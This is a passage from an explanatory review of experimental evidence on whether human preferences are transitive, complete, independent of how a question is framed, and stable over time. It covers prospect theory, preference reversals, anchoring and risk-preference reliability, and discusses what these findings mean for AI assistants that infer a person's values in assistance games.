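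The method also covers people who switch between rankings, because averaging the strength of someone's preferences over several transitive rankings gives another transitive ranking. So some people do have intransitive preferences, unless the method's assumptions about noise and speed are wrong. It is much less clear how common these preferences are outside such experiments, because both experiments used close gambles that researchers had chosen to find loops. In the most frequent loops, people accepted a chain of small trade-offs but reversed them when they compared the first gamble with the last. In one loop, people repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for slightly better odds, then accepted much worse odds for a much bigger prize, which brought them back to the first gamble. This loop runs in the opposite direction to Tversky's.

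### When people may decline to choose

Most of these experiments forced people to pick one of two gambles. Regenwetter and colleagues objected that this makes preferences look complete even when they aren't, and arbitrary picks can form loops, as with Jane's careers.

*Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports an experiment in which people could put off choosing between lotteries. After they repeated the choices, the share who violated transitivity at least once across five sets of three lotteries fell from 25 to 12 per cent. People put off hard choices between two lotteries more often than choices from longer lists, which suggests that they delayed because some pairs were hard to compare, and not simply because there were too many options.

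Other experiments tried to measure the preferential gaps described earlier, where a person neither prefers one option nor is indifferent. Cettolin and Riedl (2019) let people leave a choice between a bet with known odds and a bet with unknown odds to a random device. As the known odds improve, a person with complete preferences should switch from the unknown bet to the known one and be indifferent at no more than one point. Many participants used the device over a range of odds, which is consistent with either a preferential gap or a liking for leaving things to chance.

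In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) asked people to rank gambles and let them leave pairs unranked. About 40 per cent of participants left pairs unranked, but not often. When the researchers made them choose, they were less consistent and reversed their preferences more. Some of what looks like noise in forced choices may therefore come from people who have no preference to report. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality would infer from their nearly even choices that they value the options about equally. But as Jane's choice of career showed, people can lack a preference between two options without valuing them equally.

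### How close shoppers come to consistency

Tests of spending allow for small lapses by using the efficiency index from the last section, which falls further below 1 the more a person's purchases contradict each other. The best-known large study is *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), in which 1,182 Dutch adults each made 25 decisions about how to divide a budget between two accounts, knowing that each had an even chance of being the only one to pay out. Prices changed between decisions, which gave people many chances to contradict themselves. The average index was 0.88, so some utility function can explain a typical person's choices if we assume she wasted about 12 per cent of her budget. Scores varied a good deal, and a person one standard deviation more consistent than another had, on average, 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth.

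Most contradictions in household spending are between two purchases, as in the tea and coffee example. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) found that, on average, 7.7 per cent of violations appeared only when several purchases were chained together, so failures of transitivity are a small part of the inconsistency. Direct contradictions between purchases made at different times could come from slips or from a change in what the household wants.

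On this evidence, "approximately coherent" is a fair description of how most people rank gambles and bundles of goods, though some individuals are far from coherent. A high consistency index also doesn't mean that the utility function that fits someone's 25 laboratory decisions would fit her choices elsewhere, as a single θ requires. The phrase fits risky choices less well, because many people depart from expected utility in the same direction.

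### Certainty and small chances

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested the Allais choices from the last section and a second pair of choices that shows what economists call the common-ratio effect. The figures below come from their 1979 paper, *Prospect Theory*. The prizes were hypothetical amounts of Israeli money. 72 people answered the Allais problems, and 95 answered the common-ratio ones.

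| Problem | Safer option | Chose it | Riskier option | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allais, with a certain prize | 2,400 for certain | 82% | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400 | 18% |
| Allais, with the shared part removed | 34% chance of 2,400 | 17% | 33% chance of 2,500 | 83% |
| Common ratio, with a certain prize | 3,000 for certain | 80% | 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% |
| Common ratio, with all chances divided by four | 25% chance of 3,000 | 35% | 20% chance of 4,000 | 65% |

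Dividing every chance by four cannot change which option has the higher expected utility. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, someone who takes the certain 3,000 must value 4,000 at less than 1.25 times as much as 3,000, and someone who takes the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 must value it at more than that. If a robot watches the same person make both choices and assumes that she maximises expected utility, no value of θ will fit. If it also assumes Boltzmann rationality, it will treat one of the choices as a mistake and settle on a compromise value of θ.

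Simple slips are a poor explanation for these majorities, because they would pull both towards an even split rather than reverse one of them. Noise combined with large differences between people can explain more. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) works out how much people with stable preferences can differ in their answers when they choose between options and when they value them. If people's preferences and noise can differ in any way, stable preferences are compatible with a large share of all possible results, but some recent experiments still produced results outside that range.

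Kahneman and Tversky explained the choices with prospect theory, which changes expected utility theory in two ways. In their account, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, rather than final wealth, and dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size. People also replace each probability with a decision weight, which is generally lower than the probability except when the probability is small.

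Prelec, in *The Probability Weighting Function*, proposed a formula for these weights:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1

At α = 1 the weight equals the probability, and lower values of α distort it more. Suppose α = 0.5 and the value of a prize equals its amount. An 80 per cent chance then gets a weight of about 0.62, so the 4,000 gamble is worth about 2,490 and the person takes the certain 3,000. A 25 per cent chance gets a weight of about 0.31, which makes the 3,000 gamble worth about 920, and a 20 per cent chance gets about 0.28, which makes the 4,000 gamble worth about 1,130. With the same weighting, the person now takes the riskier gamble, as most of Kahneman and Tversky's participants did.

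Such a person can still have a complete and transitive ranking of gambles. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues class Tversky and Kahneman's later, 1992 version of prospect theory among the theories in which preferences contain no loops. But no utility function, averaged over the probabilities, reproduces her ranking. This creates a different problem for an assistance game than a loop does, because she may have a reward function but combine it with risk differently than the robot does.

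The pattern is robust. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) put the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the amounts and currencies. The results replicated for 94 per cent of the questions, though some effects were weaker. They also replicated for 12 of the 13 comparisons on which the theory depends.

### Preferences about risk, or mistakes about arithmetic?

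Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether such choices have anything to do with risk. He showed participants sets of 100 boxes of money, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, the computer would open one box at random and pay what was in it. In the "mirror" version, it would pay the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is exactly $22.50 for the example set. Participants stated the certain amount of money they considered as good as each set. A mirror involves no risk, so valuing this one at anything but $22.50 is a mistake.

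People misvalued the mirrors much as they misvalued the lotteries. They undervalued sets with many winning boxes and overvalued sets with few, and these errors reversed when the boxes held losses. This pattern was 97 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong. People who strayed further in the direction prospect theory predicts when valuing mirrors also tended to do so when valuing lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Of the 184 people in the main experiment, 14 per cent showed the pattern only when there was risk. Oprea concluded that much of the pattern comes from the difficulty of working out what a lottery is worth, and so is weak evidence of people's tastes for risk.

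Critics replied that the participants had misunderstood the task. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) found that 75 per cent had made mistakes in the comprehension questions. The other 25 per cent largely valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that 21 per cent of participants gave incoherent values, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies. Random answers would also produce the pattern, because somebody who picks a number at random between $0 and $25 will usually overvalue a set worth $2.50 and undervalue one worth $22.50.

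Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the critics' result depended on their use of medians. Among participants with no comprehension errors, the average valuation of mirrors still deviated in the direction prospect theory predicts, and mistakes on mirrors still correlated with similar departures on lotteries. Oprea also pointed out that the comprehension questions were meant to teach the rules, and that error rates fell sharply as participants worked through them. Both sides may be partly right, because a minority making large mistakes can skew the average even when the median person makes none. Two follow-up experiments with simple choices between two options also gave conflicting results. People treated mirrors almost exactly like lotteries in Ferdinand Vieider's experiment, but quite differently in George Wu's.

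Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts Oprea's basic finding but denies that it counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based the theory on general features of perception, which also apply to riskless amounts, and called its consequences "normatively unacceptable". In Wakker's view, complexity helps to explain the pattern but does not replace prospect theory. Wakker and Oprea disagree about the psychology but agree that the pattern is a poor guide to what is good for people.

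On this view, a helper should correct for the pattern. Wakker cites earlier work that does this with prospect theory, estimating the distortions and removing them from a person's choices to recover her underlying tastes. The correction could reverse a robot's decision when it chooses on someone's behalf between a certain $20 and a 90 per cent chance of $25. If she would take the $20 because she underweights the 90 per cent, the robot should take the gamble, which is worth $22.50 on average. If she would take it because she dislikes risk, the robot should take the $20. She would choose the $20 in both cases, so the robot needs evidence beyond that choice to know which applies.

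## Do people have preferences before they are asked?

A robot that cannot tell from one choice whether someone dislikes risk or misjudges the odds could ask her what the gamble is worth to her. In an assistance game, her answer reveals something about θ, which exists before anyone asks. Psychologists began to doubt that preferences exist in this way around 1970, when they found that people who choose one gamble over another often put a higher price on the one they rejected. Many came to think that preferences are constructed, meaning that people work out what they prefer while they answer, and that the form of the question affects the result.

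### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired safe bets with long shots of about the same average value. One safe bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. Its partner offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2, for an average payoff of $3.94. The researchers asked 173 students which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Anyone with a fixed value for each bet should have asked more for the one she chose.

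The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but in 83 per cent of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 did so every time they chose a safe bet. Carelessness should produce reversals in both directions, but when students chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only about 6 per cent of the time. The students were not indifferent either, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

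These bets were imaginary, so Lichtenstein and Slovic had 14 other students play for money on a roulette wheel. They gave the students long instructions and reminded them of their earlier answers before asking for a final one. The students still reversed in 56 per cent of the cases when they chose the safe bet, compared with 11 per cent when they chose the other bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview with a student who had reversed his preference. His safe bet gave him 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and otherwise cost him 100. His long shot gave him 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and otherwise cost him 150. He chose the safe bet all three times. He also priced each bet three times, always giving 400 for the safe one, and 500, 650 and 550 for the long shot. His answers conflict as follows:

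1. Given the choice, he prefers the safe bet to the long shot.
2. By pricing the long shot at 550, he implies that it is exactly as good as 550 points.
3. By pricing the safe bet at 400, he implies that it is exactly as good as 400 points.
4. He would rather have 550 points than 400, so he should prefer the long shot to the safe bet.

If he kept to these answers, a trader could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for 400. He would lose 150 points without playing either bet.

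Lichtenstein and Slovic later repeated the experiment at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, and reported the results in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. In one pair, the safe bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 of losing 5. Both bets were worth 9 chips on average, and a chip was worth 25 cents. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but 88 per cent put a higher price on the long shot. Among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87 per cent still priced the long shot higher, so a gambler's choice barely predicted which bet he would price higher.

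The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these results in 1979. They listed thirteen possible flaws, including that people may behave oddly around psychologists, and designed their experiments to remove them. The reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can evidently learn to give matching answers, but we can't tell from this which answer, if either, reflected their preference before the training.

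### Why prices and choices disagree

The student's four statements would also conflict if his choices alone formed a loop. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated the two explanations by adding a third option, a sum of money between a person's two prices, which for the student could be 475 points. He takes the safe bet over the long shot, so his choices would form a loop if he also took the long shot over 475 points and 475 points over the safe bet. If he instead took 475 points over the long shot, his choices would be consistent with one another, but not with his price of 550 for the long shot.

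Only 10 per cent of the reversals involved a loop. In the other 90 per cent, choosing and pricing gave different rankings, most often because people priced the long shot above what they would take for it when choosing. So a person can have a ranking without loops, as most people in the transitivity experiments seemed to, and still rank the options differently depending on how they are asked.

The usual explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the prize, which is already an amount of money, and don't adjust far enough downwards for the odds. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, so they give the odds more weight. As this explanation predicts, reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent when researchers replaced cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners. Reversals also occur without risk. When offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500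 in five years, 74 per cent of people chose the earlier payment, but 75 per cent put a higher price on the later one.

In another experiment, people chose between two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. The programme that saved more lives was the choice of 67 per cent. Other participants saw the same problem with one figure missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Filling in the figure is like telling a robot how many staples a paperclip is worth, so a robot that asked for the trade-off directly would reach the opposite conclusion from one that inferred it from choices.

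Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that these results make it hard to say in what sense the preferences exist. He quoted a joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate the possibilities. The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, like people who have values and report them with some bias. The second calls them as they are, like people who know their values exactly. The third says "they ain't nothing till I call them", like people who form their values while answering. Slovic thought the third fitted the evidence best. He had in mind important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as jobs, houses, surgery and environmental policies.

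Preference reversals alone do not rule out the view that people have preferences before they are asked. Choosing and pricing could each distort an existing value, just as two inaccurate bathroom scales can give different readings for the same person. A better test of the view that asking creates preferences is whether something irrelevant to an object's value can change what people say it is worth to them.

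### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec ran such a test on 55 business students in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed the students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, and asked each student to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then the most they would pay for it. Some of the answers led to real purchases, under rules that rewarded honest answers.

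Students with high digits offered much more. The table gives the average offers of three groups, ordered by the digits:

| | Lowest fifth of numbers | Middle fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $29.27 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $13.45 | $26.18 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $18.09 | $37.55 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $12.55 | $27.91 |

Psychologists call the starting number an anchor. The anchor changed how much the students offered but hardly changed how they ranked the items. Each group offered more for the rare wine than for the average one, and about twice as much for the keyboard as for the trackball. More than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball.

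Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices rather than a single value. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the average wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one. Her digits are 25, so she is asked whether she would pay $25 for each. That price falls inside both ranges, so her preferences don't determine her answer. If she happens to say yes to the average wine, the rare wine must also be worth at least $25 to her because it is better, and the prices she names later must be consistent with both judgments. Her answers then look as though they came from settled values, although a different first answer would have led to different ones.

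According to Ariely and colleagues, a person who remembered all her earlier choices and accepted transitivity would never violate it, even if she had no preferences to begin with. High scores on the consistency tests in the last section are therefore evidence that people's choices fit together, but weak evidence that their preferences existed before the first choice.

The students may not have known how much they would enjoy the products, so the researchers turned to an unpleasant noise that people could sample in full before pricing it. They asked some of the 132 participants whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others the same question about 50 cents, and gave the rest no figure. Each person then stated the smallest payment they would accept to hear it for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times for each length. The group asked about 10 cents wanted 40 cents on average, and the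 group asked about 50 cents wanted 60. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises, but their prices did not converge over the nine rounds.

A further experiment shows how the first price people name affects their later ones. Participants named the payment they wanted for listening to noises of 100, 300 and 600 seconds, some starting with the shortest and some with the longest. Those who started with the 600-second noise wanted $5.16 for it on average, while those who heard it last wanted $7.15. The first group had lowered their prices for the shorter noises, and the second group had raised theirs from a first price of $3.78. Within each group, prices rose sensibly with length.

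The same participants also ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or paying a fine for a late video, and the anchor did not affect the ranking. So people seem to have had a fairly settled view of how bad the noise was compared with other things, but much less idea of how to convert that into dollars. A robot that has to weigh a person's comfort against her money needs the conversion as well as the ranking.

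### How much an arbitrary number matters

Later experiments suggest that random numbers affect people's valuations much less than these results imply. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), ran the test on students in a laboratory, with similar goods and computer-generated random numbers. The correlation between the anchor and the stated value was 0.32 to 0.52 in 2003. In their three experiments with goods it ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, and in a fourth with simple lotteries it never exceeded 0.08. In the second experiment, people with the lowest anchors offered $31 for a keyboard and people with the highest offered $28.

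The two sets of experiments differed in that Fudenberg and colleagues used undergraduates instead of business students, changed some of the goods, and did not use social security numbers as anchors. The last change may matter, because a third of the participants in an earlier study thought an anchor based on their social security number was informative. Fudenberg and colleagues concluded that anchoring is real but small. In their first experiment, people with the highest anchors asked more than people with the lowest for all six goods, though usually by less than 50%.

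*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides) combined 53 studies of how much people said they would pay or accept for something. The average correlation between anchor and valuation was 0.27 to 0.29, depending on the statistical model, and effects tended to be smaller in later studies. The correlation was about 0.2 for explicitly random anchors and 0.4 for anchors with some relevance, such as a price that another buyer had supposedly paid. A correlation of 0.2 means that the anchor accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in valuations, compared with 10 to 27 per cent for the products in the 2003 study.

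The newest and largest review, Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 results and finds that high and low anchors shift answers apart by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect even after corrections for unpublished studies. This need not contradict the evidence above, because the review includes numerical judgements of every kind, such as estimates of unknown quantities, where a hint is useful. The effect is also smaller, or absent, when the anchor is a random number. In the review, payment for accurate answers is associated with weaker anchoring, although an experiment on 1,968 people reported in the preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*, found no such difference.

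The strong claim that a meaningless number can triple what someone will pay for a keyboard has not held up. This doesn't require people to have an exact value in mind, since a random number would also have little effect on someone with a narrow range of acceptable prices. Relevant anchors have a larger effect than random ones, so people who change their answers with the context may often be responding sensibly to the information in it.

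### When the question carries information

*Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) develops this idea into a reply to the whole tradition. They accept that people construct preferences, but deny that this makes the preferences incoherent. Rationality doesn't require a person to have a value ready for every object she might meet, and she could construct values on the spot consistently. Psychologists usually infer construction from inconsistency, so the two ideas have become hard to separate.

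In framing effects, two descriptions of the same fact lead to different judgements. People think better of a medical treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate than of one with a 10 per cent mortality rate. But speakers are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, and to describe a new treatment by its survival rate if more patients survive than under the old one. A patient who hears "survival" therefore has some reason to think the treatment is better than the alternatives. When experimenters blocked such inferences, the framing effect weakened.

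A default, the option people get if they do nothing, can work in the same way. Countries that make everyone an organ donor unless they object have far more donors than countries that ask people to sign up. In one experiment, people who learned that policymakers had made donation the default inferred that the policymakers thought donating was a good idea. In another, people who imagined setting the policy were much more likely to make donation the default if they were willing to donate themselves. A default is therefore a fair clue to what the person who set it recommends. Undecided people may rely on that clue, and a third of the students in that research were unsure whether they wanted to be donors.

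McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the usual, static test of coherence is the wrong one when context is informative. It requires a person's choices to stay the same whatever the frame, the default or the other options on offer. Under their dynamic test, her choices can change with the context and still be coherent, as long as the context's effect on her beliefs, and the effect of those beliefs on her preferences, together account for the change.

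Sher and McKenzie applied the test to a known reversal about hiring a programmer. Both candidates have the same degree. Candidate A has a 3.8 grade average and has written 10 programs in a made-up language called YT, while candidate B has a 3.1 average and has written 70. People who see only one candidate offer A the higher salary, but people who see both offer more to B. The reversal looks like a change of mind about how much experience matters.

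The researchers suspected that people were using the candidates to work out what counted as a lot of experience. Someone who doesn't know whether 10 YT programs is many or few, and who sees only candidate A, may assume that 10 is about normal. The researchers asked participants to estimate the low, average and high numbers of programs among all the applicants, and the estimates depended on which candidates the participants had seen. They then gave these estimates as background facts to new participants, each of whom saw only one candidate. The salaries they offered showed the same reversal, so the difference in beliefs was enough to produce it without any change in how much people cared about experience.

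The reply has limits, some of which McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge. They do not claim that people construct preferences rationally in every respect. One study they cite looked at how adding a third product to a menu, for instance one clearly worse than one of the original two, changes people's choices between those two. The researchers measured what people inferred about quality from the menu and calculated how much this should shift their choices a week later. The actual shift was somewhat larger, though inference explained most of it. The programmer experiment also depends on a language nobody had heard of, and the same explanation should matter less for things people know well.

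Inference from the anchor is a poor explanation for anchoring on random numbers. In one of the noise experiments, Ariely and colleagues gave people anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order, each with a different noise. By the third noise, everyone had seen the same three anchors, so people who treated them as information should have asked for about the same price. But those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, and those who had started with 10 cents asked for 45.

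The gambling reversals are even harder to explain this way. The student in the interview knew all the odds and prizes, and being asked for a price told him nothing new about either bet. A change in his beliefs about the bets probably doesn't explain why he chose the one he had priced at 400 points over the one he had priced at 550.

### Learning θ by asking

If people have values and each kind of question distorts their answers, θ exists, but the machine needs a theory of the distortion to infer it. If it asks the student only for prices, it will become more and more confident that he prefers the long shot. If it asks only for choices, it will become equally confident that he prefers the safe bet. If it mixes the two, its conclusion will depend on how many of each it asks for. Lowering β for one kind of question would only partly help, because these errors are biased in one direction.

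If people construct their values while answering, the first question helps create the θ that the machine is trying to learn. An assistance game cannot represent this, because no action in it can change θ. Consistent answers would then mislead the machine, since people keep later answers in line with earlier ones. Random anchors have only a small effect on people's answers, but relevant anchors have about twice the correlation with them, and a price that a capable assistant suggests will not look random to the person it is helping.

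Slovic quotes a proposal that people who survey the public about environmental policy should work "not as archaeologists" but "as architects", helping respondents build values they can defend, for example by considering each aspect of a decision in turn. He also describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's worry that doctors may shape a patient's preferences when they explain her options. MacLean thought doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but he gave no simple rules for it. An assistant that asks questions would be in a similar position, and the instruction to maximise θ would not specify which θ it should help the user build.

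If people are instead drawing sensible conclusions from the question, θ may be stable while their beliefs change, and the machine has to consider what it is telling them. For example, an assistant might preselect a pension plan because it guesses that the user would like it, and she might accept because she takes the preselection as advice. If the assistant then counts her acceptance as evidence of what she wants, it is partly learning from its own guess.

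The assistant can guard against this by stating the relevant facts. McKenzie and colleagues expect someone who knows that the standard treatment has an 85 per cent survival rate to care little whether a doctor describes a new one as having 80 per cent survival or 20 per cent mortality. Stating the facts also helps the assistant tell the explanations apart. If the effect of the wording disappears once the person has the facts, it probably came from her beliefs, and her answers can still be evidence of a stable θ. If the effect remains, more questions in the same wording will not help.

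## How stable are preferences over time and across tasks?

Because θ is static in an assistance game, what the machine learns about a person today should still be true next month and in different situations. Researchers test this by measuring the same people's preferences twice, or by measuring the same preference in two ways. Much of this work concerns risk preference, a person's willingness to take chances.

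The usual statistic for repeated measurements is the test–retest correlation. It is 1 if people keep exactly the same positions relative to one another, and 0 if a person's first score doesn't help predict their second.

### Measuring risk preference twice

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, tested 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin on 39 measures of risk-taking over a day. Participants answered questions about their willingness to take risks and about risky habits such as smoking. They also did tasks, most of them for money, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that could burst. Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated all the measures.

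*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 long-running surveys covering 579,114 people and 358 measures of risk preference.

| Kind of measure | Frey and colleagues: correlation after six months | Bagaïni and colleagues: reliability | Bagaïni and colleagues: correlation with other measures of the same kind |
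|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Self-reported risky habits | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Reliability here is the estimated correlation between two measurements taken with no time between them, so only measurement error lowers it. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives the common rules of thumb that a measure should correlate at 0.8 with itself on a retest and at 0.5 with other measures of the same thing. None of the averages in the table reaches these levels, although the reliability of questions about smoking was 0.91.

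Frey and colleagues also calculated a general factor, a single score for what the measures have in common, much as general intelligence is for mental tests. It was very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between scores taken six months apart. Mata, Frey and colleagues noted in a 2018 review that it accounts for over half of the systematic variation in risk measures. The systematic variation, the part explained by all the factors together, was only 31 per cent of the differences in people's scores. The general factor explained 61 per cent of that 31 per cent, or about 19 per cent of the total. It explained little or nothing of what people did in the tasks.

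The stable part is mostly how people describe themselves, and these descriptions seem to be informative. In research on impulsivity that Frey and colleagues cite, self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with reports by people who knew the person, while task results correlated with those reports at about 0.1. Frey and colleagues suggest that people rate themselves by recalling episodes from their lives, but may construct a preference on the spot when given an unfamiliar task.

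Measuring risk preferences is a problem for assistance games. Someone's statement that "I am fairly willing to take risks" may stay true for years, but a robot can't work out from it whether to take $20 for certain or a 90 per cent chance of $25 on their behalf. A lottery task gives a number precise enough to decide this, but the number is likely to be different the next time the person does the task.

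### Error or real change?

Suppose a woman picks a safe lottery in March and a risky one in September. She may have become more willing to take risks, or she may have misread the question in March. Two measurements cannot distinguish these explanations, because both error and change lower the correlation between people's earlier and later choices. Measurements at several intervals can help, because a misreading is as likely after a day as after five years, while real change builds up with time.

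Bagaïni and colleagues use a model with this structure. The correlation between two measurements t years apart is

r(t) = reliability × (1 − c × (1 − s^t))

Here c is the share of the differences between people, excluding measurement error, that can change. The value of s, between 0 and 1, is how strongly this changeable part carries over from one year to the next. If reliability is 0.6, c is 0.5 and s is 0.8, the correlation is 0.6 for back-to-back measurements, 0.54 after a year and 0.40 after five, and it never falls below 0.3. If people did not change, it would stay at 0.6.

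For self-reports, the estimated correlations fall substantially as the time between measurements grows, which is a sign of real change. For tasks, the correlations have less room to fall because they are already low when no time has passed, so most of the inconsistency is present from the start.

But the model counts anything that does not last until the next measurement as error, including slips, passing moods and preferences that someone constructs for the occasion. As with Boltzmann noise, the model does not distinguish mistakes from brief changes in what the person wants.

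A high correlation can also hide change. If everyone became more cautious by the same amount, people would keep their relative positions and the correlation would be 1, even though everyone's θ had changed.

Economists have often attributed changes in choice to circumstances. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?* describes an influential argument by George Stigler and Gary Becker that tastes are stable and choices vary because prices, incomes and other conditions do. A designer who adds such conditions to the state in an assistance game takes the same approach. This approach has had little success in explaining unstable answers about time preference, or how people trade off money now against money later. Frey and colleagues cite a study in which changes in people's social and economic circumstances did not account for the instability.

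### Different tasks, different answers

Measurement error also makes two tasks correlate less strongly than the preferences behind them do. Researchers correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tasks' reliabilities. In the experiment by Frey and colleagues, the average correlation between tasks was only 0.08. If each task had a reliability of 0.46, the corrected correlation would be 0.08/0.46, or about 0.17, which is still very weak. Frey and colleagues corrected every pair of measures and still found a clear gap between the tasks and the self-reports, although the tasks were so noisy that the correction badly inflated some correlations.

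The larger analysis supports the same conclusion. Unreliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well measures agreed. It mattered much more whether two measures were of the same kind and concerned the same area of life, such as health or investment. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (*The risk elicitation puzzle*, 2017) also found that people's risk preference changes considerably with the method used to measure it, and questioned whether any single task gives a valid measure. On this evidence, a robot that learned someone's attitude to risk from her insurance choices might know little about how she would want it to invest her savings.

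### Deciding who gets a kidney

People's preferences about how to treat others can also change from day to day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain and how many people depended on them. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions came up in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order.

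On three of these six questions, nearly everyone favoured the same patient. In the larger study, the 82 participants gave their own usual answer to these at least 99 per cent of the time, and to three questions that divided the group 86 to 88 per cent of the time. By Birnbaum's formula for repeated questions, someone who departs from their usual answer 14 per cent of the time will give two different answers about 24 per cent of the time when asked twice. Few of the changes look like careless clicks, because people could correct their answers and did so in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

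In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study and analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the question involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Models from sessions further apart differed more, as they would if people were really changing. Some people came to rely on fewer of the patients' features, while others varied without a clear pattern.

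Keswani and colleagues think that an AI system should follow changes in preference that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness. The two are hard to tell apart from choices alone. A person who starts to consider only the years of life gained may have decided that nothing else should count, or she may be bored with the survey.

### How preferences settle and shift

Practice can make preferences steadier. In Hoeffler and Ariely's *Constructing Stable Preferences* (1999), 39 students chose a microwave oven from three options twelve times, then rated all six ovens in the experiment. In the first six rounds, 60 per cent of the choices went to an oven that the student later rated below another one on offer, compared with 49 per cent in the last six. Picking at random would give about 67 per cent, so the students' preferences were far from settled even at the end. Some of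 the improvement may have occurred because the later choices were closer in time to the ratings.

In another of their experiments, 84 students earned points by listening to unpleasant noises. Some began with difficult choices, where each noise had some advantage, and others with easy ones, where one noise was clearly the better deal. Those who began with easy choices were more confident in their later preferences but no more consistent, so people's confidence in their preferences may be a poor guide to how settled those preferences are.

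Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish this settling of preferences from acquiring a taste. Many people who start with light, sweet beers come to prefer bitter ones. A robot that fixed its estimate of θ after such a person's first few beers would keep buying light, sweet ones.

Preferences can also shift briefly to suit a decision. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked 28 students to rate features of jobs. The students then imagined choosing between a job with better pay and more holiday and one with a shorter commute and a private office. Immediately after choosing, they gave ratings that had shifted in favour of the chosen job. A week later, the ratings were back to about where they had started. In a second experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, the ratings returned to about their starting point within 10 to 15 minutes for three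 of the four groups of choosers.

The shifts exaggerated the students' existing preferences without reversing them, but one effect lasted longer. On a scale from 0 to 8, students at first gave an average importance of 5.7 to the aspects on which the job they later chose was worse. This fell to 4.6 after the choice and was still 4.8 a week later. Such weights are what θ should record, so a machine that learns from a recent decision may underestimate how much the drawbacks matter to the person. Simon and colleagues suggest that the temporary enthusiasm may help explain why shops can charge so much for warranties at the time of purchase.

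### Showing raters the same AI answers again

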